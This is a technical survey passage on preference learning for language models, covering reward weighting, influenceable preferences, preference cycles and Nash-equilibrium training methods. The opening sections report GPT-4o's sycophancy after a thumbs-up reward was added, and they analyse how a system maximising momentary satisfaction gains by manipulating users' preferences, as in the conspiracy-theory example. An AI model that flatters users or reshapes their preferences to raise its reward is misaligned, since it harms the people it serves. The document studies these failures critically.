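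Futurism's *Flattening Flattery* quotes OpenAI's explanation that the update had added a reward signal based on ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. Together with other changes, this weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

Changing the weights in a combined reward can reverse a ranking even when the individual scores stay the same. Suppose a frank answer scores 2 on the main signal and 1 on user feedback, while a flattering answer scores 1 and 4. If user feedback has weight w and the main signal has weight 1 − w, the frank answer's combined reward is 2 − w and the flattering answer's is 1 + 3w. The flattering answer ranks higher once w exceeds ¼. Training could improve the combined reward at every step and still make the model more sycophantic.

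*The User Is Always… a Genius!* reports that before release, some expert testers found the model slightly "off", but users in trial groups rated it well, and the company released the update. Those ratings were a poor measure of this change because they probably favored answers that please people in the moment, as the new signal did.

OpenAI first responded in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, saying that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and planned to give much more weight to users' long-term satisfaction. Weighting long-term satisfaction more heavily removes some incentives to please people in ways that harm them, but it can create others, because over a longer period a model can also change what satisfies them.

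### Whose standard should count

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) studies preferences that depend on the system's own actions. In one example, a system can show conspiracy theories to Bob, who doesn't want to see them. The first one scores −100 by his standards. It also turns him into a conspiracy theorist, so each later one scores +100. A system that maximises Bob's satisfaction as he feels it at each moment will therefore convert him if it plans more than two steps ahead.

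Short planning horizons have the opposite weakness of ignoring delayed effects. A system that plans only one step ahead will choose clickbait, which pleases people at once but later makes them distrust the recommendations. A longer horizon may prevent this. Carroll and colleagues conclude that no choice of horizon removes every incentive to influence people.

They compare eight answers to the question of whose standard the system should serve:

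| Standard | Case for it | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| The person's at each moment | That is the person living through the moment | Rewards making people easier to satisfy |
| The person's at the end | People often judge better in hindsight | Ignores earlier wishes, so manipulation can pay even in a single step |
| The person's at the start | Later changes of mind earn the system nothing | Can lock in early views, or make the later person miserable |
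| The one the person would have had without the system | Leaves room for natural change | Gives up on helping people develop further, and can still reward influence |
| The person's at each moment, with any influence forbidden | Allows help without manipulation | May permit little except doing nothing |
| The person's now, looking one step ahead | The system can't plan long-term influence | Permits clickbait and makes the system less capable |
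| One chosen as correct | Some preferences are better informed than others | Somebody has to choose it |
| Every standard the person could come to hold | No version of the person ends up worse off than without the system | Often only doing nothing qualifies |

Carroll and colleagues use the example of Derek to argue against relying on a person's initial standard, even though doing so seems to remove any reason to change people. Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he will hate it once he is one. A system that serves his initial standard encourages him to become a poet and then to remain one, although he loses 10 per step by the standard he holds by then. If Bob starts as a conspiracy theorist, a system following the same rule keeps him one, even if he later changes his mind.

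Existing methods already use options from this list, usually implicitly. Carroll and colleagues compare recommender systems that maximise clicks to the first row, and ordinary RLHF, in which people rate finished answers, to the second. Son and colleagues place non-stationary DPO between two other rows. It treats current preferences as the correct ones, and then serves future users by those earlier preferences.

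Mathematics alone isn't enough to choose a row, because with the same numbers and a different story, changing Bob's preferences could look like good teaching or successful therapy. The last row doesn't require a judgment about which influence is legitimate. It is the closest of the eight to a monotone guarantee, although it compares the system with having no system rather than with its previous version. A developer could apply the same test to each update and accept only those that make the model no worse by any standard its users might come to hold. Progress would then be monotone by all of those standards, but it could stop at the first Pareto-critical point, as it does for the two evaluators who take turns.

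## Preferences that form cycles and answers that lose variety, from 2023

A group's verdict on an answer can depend on what the group compares it with, even if no member changes their mind. Suppose three people rank three answers. The first ranks them A, B, C, the second B, C, A, and the third C, A, B. Two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A.

No score can represent these majorities, because A's reward would have to be higher than B's, B's higher than C's, and C's higher than A's. A Bradley-Terry reward model trained on equal numbers of all three comparisons would give the answers equal rewards, so it would predict an even split for every pair, although the true split is two to one.

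### A new opponent after every update

Instead of using scores, a developer could train the policy to beat its own latest version. The objective at step t is then the win rate against π_t, so it changes with every update even though the evaluators stay the same. If the policy starts by always answering A, the best reply is C, which two-thirds of the evaluators prefer to A. The best reply to C is B, and the best reply to B is A.

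| Update | Policy always answers | Win rate against previous version | Win rate against first version |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | A | – | 50% |
| 1 | C | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | B | 67% | 33% |
| 3 | A | 67% | 50% |

Every update raises the win rate against the current opponent from 50% to 67%. The new policy then becomes the opponent, and the win rate falls back to 50% because any policy ties with a copy of itself. This drift cancels the whole gain, as it did for the two evaluators who took turns.

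Liu, Oikonomou and colleagues (2024), in *COMAL*, observed this cycle in a simulation where B beats A 90% of the time, C beats B 90% of the time and A beats C 80% of the time. They repeatedly applied DPO to fresh comparisons of the latest policy's answers, and the policy kept jumping from one answer to another, giving a single answer almost every time between jumps. Hu, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Towards General Preference Alignment*, train image generators by self-play and don't use full best replies, to avoid this cycling.

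A random mixture escapes the cycle. If the policy gives the three answers with probabilities a, b and c, the win rates against it in the example are

- ½ + (b − c)/6 for always answering A,
- ½ + (c − a)/6 for always answering B,
- ½ + (a − b)/6 for always answering C.

The three fractions add up to zero, so unless all of them are zero, at least one is positive, and the corresponding answer beats the policy. They are all zero only if a = b = c, so the even mixture is the only policy that nothing beats.

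### Learning to be unbeaten

Munos, Valko and colleagues (2023), in *Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, made such a policy the goal of training. They replace the reward model with a preference model, which reads two answers together and estimates the probability that a random person prefers the first. The policy should then maximise its win rate against the strongest possible rival:

max over π of the minimum over π′ of P(π ≻ π′),

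where P(π ≻ π′) is the probability that a person prefers an answer from π to one from π′. This is a game between two policies. Its solution is a Nash equilibrium, a state in which neither player can gain by changing strategy alone. The game is symmetric, so an equilibrium policy wins at least 50% of comparisons with any rival.

The equilibrium also changes smoothly as the mix of evaluators changes. Munos and colleagues describe three types of people whose combined preferences form a cycle. When the first type makes up 32.3% of the population, the first answer has the highest reward, so a policy that only maximises reward always gives that answer. If the share rises to 34.3%, that policy switches completely to the second answer. At the equilibrium, each of these two answers has a probability of 33.8% in one case and 32.8% in the other.

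The contrast is weaker in practice, because RLHF normally includes a KL penalty. The two rewards differ by only about 0.02. If the reference policy gives both answers equal probability and the penalty weight β is 0.1 (the DPO formulas called this weight τ), the odds would only move from 1.2:1 in favour of the first answer to 1.2:1 in favour of the second.

A preference model should also need less retraining as the policy changes. It predicts the share of people who prefer one answer to another, and unlike a reward model's score, that share doesn't depend on which other answers are in the training data. With limited data, a preference model can still be wrong about answers unlike those it was trained on.

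### Outward spirals

Smaller updates than a full best reply do not solve the problem. A standard choice is the multiplicative update, which raises the probability of answers that beat the current policy:

π_{t+1}(y) ∝ π_t(y)·exp(ηP(y ≻ π_t)).

In the example, let π* be the even mixture and measure the distance to it by KL(π*‖π_t). One update changes this distance by exactly

log Σ π_t(y)·exp(η(P(y ≻ π_t) − ½)).

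The exponents average to zero under π_t, because π_t ties with itself. The average of an exponential is at least the exponential of the average, so the sum is at least 1 and its logarithm is at least zero. The distance therefore never falls, and it grows at every step unless the policy is already at the equilibrium.

Near the even mixture with η = 1, the policy's distance from the equilibrium grows by about 0.9% per update and doubles in about 75 updates. The policy circles the equilibrium about once every 65 updates, and each circle multiplies the distance by about 1.8. With η = 0.1, a circle takes ten times as many updates and increases the distance by 6%. GAN researchers had already found almost the same behavior in the simplest two-player game.

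The average of the policies still converges because multiplicative updates have low regret. By the argument for averaged players, the average of T policies comes within order 1/√T of the equilibrium. But using this average means storing every version and drawing one at random for each answer. At two bytes per parameter, a thousand versions of a model with 8 billion parameters would take about 16 terabytes. Averaging the parameters instead gives one network, but its answers are generally not an average of the original networks' answers. Most later work therefore looks for methods whose final policy converges.

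### Convergence by staying near a reference

The usual way to stop the spiral is to penalise each player by β times the KL divergence from a reference policy. The penalty damps the motion and gives the regularised game a single equilibrium, but it also moves that equilibrium away from the original one. Suppose the reference policy in the example gives A, B and C with probabilities of 80%, 10% and 10%. With β = 0.1, the regularised equilibrium is about 63%, 7% and 30%, and a rival that always answers C beats it 59% of the time. With β = 0.01, the same rival wins 50.8% of the time.

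Reducing β makes convergence slower, however. In the method of Munos and colleagues, called Nash-MD, the policy trains against a blend of itself and the reference. After T updates, its KL distance from the regularised equilibrium is at most

8/(β²(T + 1)).

This is 0.08 after 10,000 updates when β = 0.1, but reaching the same accuracy takes a million updates when β = 0.01. The proof assumes exact win rates and a separate adjustable probability for every answer.

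In a summarisation test judged by a large language model, the best version of Nash-MD beat ordinary RLHF in 59.8% of comparisons, pure self-play in 59.2%, and a version trained only against the initial policy in 84%. Munos and colleagues caution that the comparison with RLHF is not fair, because Nash-MD used a preference model and RLHF used a reward model.

Zhou, Fazel and Du (2025), in *Extragradient Preference Optimization (EGPO)*, use the extragradient idea of taking a trial step before each real one. For N possible answers and noise of variance σ², the expected KL distance is at most

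(1 − ηβ)^T·KL₀ + 4σ² log(3N)/β,

where KL₀ is the initial distance. Without noise, the distance shrinks by a constant factor per update. A suitably small β also brings the policy within δ of the original equilibrium in about 1/δ updates.

But the theorem requires η to be at most 1/(β + 2N + 1), where N is the number of possible answers. With three answers and β = 0.1, the guaranteed bound on the distance halves every 49 updates. With a million answers, halving it takes 14 million updates, and a language model can produce far more than a million answers.

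The evidence that the method works on language models therefore comes from experiments. Zhou and colleagues fine-tuned a Gemma 2 model with 2 billion parameters, using preferences supplied by another model of the same size. The fine-tuned model beat the reference policy in up to 77.4% of comparisons, compared with at most 72.9% for Nash-MD. It won 53 to 56% of direct comparisons with Nash-MD.

In the same test, another method, magnetic preference optimisation, beat Nash-MD head to head but did slightly worse than Nash-MD against the reference. Zhou and colleagues take this as a sign of non-transitive preferences. The evidence is weak because both methods beat the reference, so the results don't form a cycle. Policies that give varied answers can also produce such patterns even when each answer has a fixed score, much as some sets of dice beat each other in a circle.

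### The moving rival in a descent lemma

These proofs treat the probability of each answer as a separate quantity, but a neural network changes many probabilities at once. *Proximal Point Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (Tiapkin, Calandriello and colleagues, 2025) works with the network's parameters instead. It measures how far the policy falls short of a tie against its best rival, with KL penalties included. Its descent lemma adds a drift term to the usual progress term, because each update changes both the opponent and the best reply to it.

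Their bound on this drift shrinks to zero as the policy approaches the equilibrium, unlike drift with an outside cause. The proof requires β to be large enough. Progress then always outweighs the drift, and with exact gradients the shortfall shrinks by a constant factor per step. In their simulations, all the competing methods sometimes got worse from one update to the next.

The remedy is to add a second penalty, with weight λ, for moving away from the previous round's policy. This stabilises each round without changing the final solution, because the previous and current policies are identical there. If each round ends close to its own equilibrium, the KL distance to the overall solution shrinks by a factor of at least 1 + β/(2λ) per round, down to an error floor. The simulations use λ = 10β, which gives a reduction of at least about 5% per round.

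Ignoring logarithmic factors, reaching accuracy δ takes on the order of 1/δ² human comparisons for a single prompt and 1/δ⁴ for many prompts. The assumptions hold for some simple families of policies, but not for networks in general.

The practical version, Nash Prox, replaces the previous round's policy with a slowly moving average of the parameters, similar to the target network in deep Q-learning. With a Gemma 3 model of 4 billion parameters, it won 53.4% of comparisons against an online version of DPO and 56.3% against self-play without the second penalty. Tiapkin and colleagues left Nash-MD and EGPO out of this test because the available implementations were too slow. EGPO's trial step was not enough to stabilise training in the simulations with neural policies.

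### Removing the bias

COMAL, the method of Liu and colleagues, repeatedly solves a game that penalises distance from a reference policy, and makes each solution the next reference. Because the reference changes, the penalty doesn't tie the policy to its starting point. They prove that KL(π*‖π_t), the divergence between an equilibrium policy π* and the policy π_t after round t, never rises from one round to the next, and that π_t converges to an equilibrium of the original game without the penalty.

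This is a monotone guarantee, but for a distance that nobody can measure without knowing the equilibrium. Other measures of quality can still get worse. Starting from the reference of 80%, 10% and 10% in the three-answer example, with β = 0.1, the rounds go as follows:

| Round | A, B, C | KL distance to the even mixture | Win rate of the best rival |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80%, 10%, 10% | 0.511 | 61.7% |
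| 1 | 63%, 7%, 30% | 0.356 | 59.4% |
| 2 | 36%, 10%, 54% | 0.202 | 54.3% |
| 3 | 21%, 21%, 58% | 0.123 | 56.2% |
| 4 | 18%, 35%, 46% | 0.069 | 54.6% |

In round 3 the policy is closer to the equilibrium in KL divergence than before, but easier to beat. The divergence fell because it depends heavily on the rarest answer, B, which has become more common. The policy is easier to beat because the excess of C, which the best rival exploits, has grown.

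Liu, Oikonomou and colleagues (2026) prove in *COMAL*, an expanded version of the paper, that solving each round approximately is enough. They also show that a single regularised game with a small β can bring the policy within δ of the original equilibrium in about 1/δ² updates.

In the 2024 experiments, a Qwen2 model with 1.5 billion parameters trained for up to 42 iterations. Self-play without a reference improved fastest at first, then fell behind as its answers grew longer. Performance with a fixed reference started to decline after five passes through the prompts, while COMAL kept improving until the sixth. But COMAL's best model won only 51.3% of comparisons with the best fixed-reference model. In the 2026 experiments, COMAL won at least 60.2% against every competing method with Llama 3 8B and at least 56.8% with Qwen2.5 7B. The preference model that guided training was also used to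 judge the 2024 results, so those win rates measure how well each method's answers matched that model's preferences rather than people's.

Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2025) use no penalty in *Unregularized Linear Convergence in Zero-Sum Game from Preference Feedback*. Their optimistic multiplicative update uses the previous step to predict the next one. In the three-answer example with η = 1, it halves the KL distance in about 75 updates near the equilibrium, whereas the plain update doubles it.

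In general, they prove that the distance shrinks exponentially after an initial period. The guaranteed speed is proportional to the cube of the smallest probability in the equilibrium. Even if the equilibrium makes all answers equally likely, going from 10 answers to 100 makes this factor a thousand times smaller. Their experiments covered games with 10 answers and neural policies with 100 answers, but no language models. With 10 answers, the optimistic method converged to the original equilibrium, while the regularised methods levelled off at an error set by β.

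The convergence proofs for the optimistic update and for COMAL's repeated rounds both assume an equilibrium that gives every possible answer a nonzero probability. But a language model can produce gibberish, and an answer that loses to every other answer has zero probability in any equilibrium. So the assumption fails unless somebody first limits the model to answers worth considering.

### Narrow answers from a fixed reward

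An equilibrium contains a variety of answers only if preferences call for it. If 51% of people prefer A to B, the only equilibrium of the unregularised game is to answer A every time. Reward maximisation has the same tendency, and the KL penalty limits it by an amount that a short derivation makes exact. The objective is

E[R(y)] − β·KL(π‖π_ref).

Define π*(y) = π_ref(y)·exp(R(y)/β)/Z, where Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. This is the DPO formula for the reward, solved for the policy. Substituting that formula for R(y) turns the objective into

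β log Z − β·KL(π‖π*).

Only the second term depends on π, and it is largest when π = π*. The best policy therefore gives each answer y a probability proportional to its reference probability times exp(R(y)/β), and the odds of y over another answer y′ are their reference odds times exp((R(y) − R(y′))/β).

With β = 0.1, a reward gap of 1 multiplies the preferred answer's odds by e¹⁰, or about 22,000. With equal reference probabilities, an answer that 27% of people prefer would appear about once in 22,000 attempts. With β = 1, the policy would reproduce the 73 to 27 split in people's preferences.

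This narrowing happens on a fixed objective, so it does not prove that the objective has drifted. It also differs from GAN mode collapse, in which the favoured output can keep changing. An engineer could look for the cause by freezing the evaluator and continuing to train. If the favourite answers then stop changing, a fixed reward is enough to explain the narrowing, but if they keep rotating, a preference cycle is more likely.

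Repeated training can narrow the policy even with a large β. If each round uses the previous policy as its reference, ten rounds with β = 1 and the same reward multiply the odds by the same factor as one round with β = 0.1. This fits the loss of variety that Wolf and colleagues saw when policies continued from one round to the next. Lee, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Provably Efficient Regularized Online RLHF with Generalized Bilinear Preferences*, also name diversity collapse as a frequent result of maximising a preference signal without a penalty.

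Under the formula, two answers with equal rewards keep the same relative odds they had in the reference policy. If one was a hundred times rarer than the other, it remains a hundred times rarer, so the objective never restores lost variety.

Annotators may also like typical text. Suppose the reward contains an extra α log π_ref(y), which favours answers the reference model already finds likely. The best policy is then proportional to

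π_ref(y)^(1 + α/β)·exp(R(y)/β),

where R now excludes this bonus. With α = β = 0.1, training squares the reference probabilities. People would need only a slight bias to cause this. They would choose an answer that is ten times as typical 56% of the time over one that is otherwise equally good, and training would turn odds of 10 to 1 into 100 to 1.

Raising β is the simplest remedy, but it also weakens the effect of the reward. Replacing the KL penalty with a bonus for varied output would make the best policy proportional to exp(R/β), so equally good answers would be equally likely. It would also make bad answers more likely. With β = 0.1, if there were one good answer and a million bad ones, each with a reward 1 lower, the bad answers would together have 98% of the probability.

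Other penalties lie between these extremes, and Lee and colleagues cite earlier work that used mixtures of KL penalties to get more varied answers. They prove that fast learning does not require a KL penalty. For any strongly convex penalty, the total shortfall against the best rival grows only with the square of log T, provided the preferences depend on a limited number of known features and the available answers cover those features well.

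### When the evaluator changes after the policy has narrowed

A policy that trains on its own output learns little about answers it rarely gives. If B appears once in 22,000 attempts, a batch of 64 answers to the same prompt has a 0.3% chance of containing it, so evaluators who now prefer B would usually see only A.

Even with exact gradients, a policy that nearly always gives one answer recovers slowly. Suppose the policy chooses between A and B, and its only parameter is u, the logarithm of the odds of A. If p is the probability of A, the gradient of the expected reward with respect to u is p(1 − p) times the reward gap. The gradient of the KL penalty contains the same factor, which is close to zero when p is near 0 or 1.

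Let the reference be even, train the policy to its optimum with a reward gap of 1 in favour of A, and then reverse the gap. With a step size of 1, the recovery takes approximately this long:

| β | Odds of A before the change | Updates until the odds are even |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7 | 3 |
| 0.2 | 148 | 90 |
| 0.1 | 22,026 | 11,600 |
| 0.05 | 485 million | 250 million |

Multiplicative updates would need far fewer steps. They change u itself by a fixed amount per unit of reward gap, so even without a penalty they would take about 10 updates at β = 0.1 and 20 at β = 0.05. But they require the win rate or reward of every answer, including those the policy almost never produces.

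Nan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Exploration for Iterative Nash Preference Optimization*, prove that the usual iterative form of Nash learning can become exponentially less efficient as 1/β grows, because the policy's own updates do not explore enough. They remove this exponential dependence by adding a supervised fine-tuning term and a second policy that searches for informative answers. They study learning a fixed set of preferences, not adapting to new ones.

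The failed recoveries that Wolf and colleagues saw after over-optimised rounds also suggest that narrowed language models adapt poorly to a new evaluator. But the standard was fixed there too, and lost variety was only one possible reason for the failures. The evidence is therefore strong in small models and indirect in large ones. A large network might also recover faster than the table suggests, since training on one prompt can make a neglected kind of answer more likely on others.
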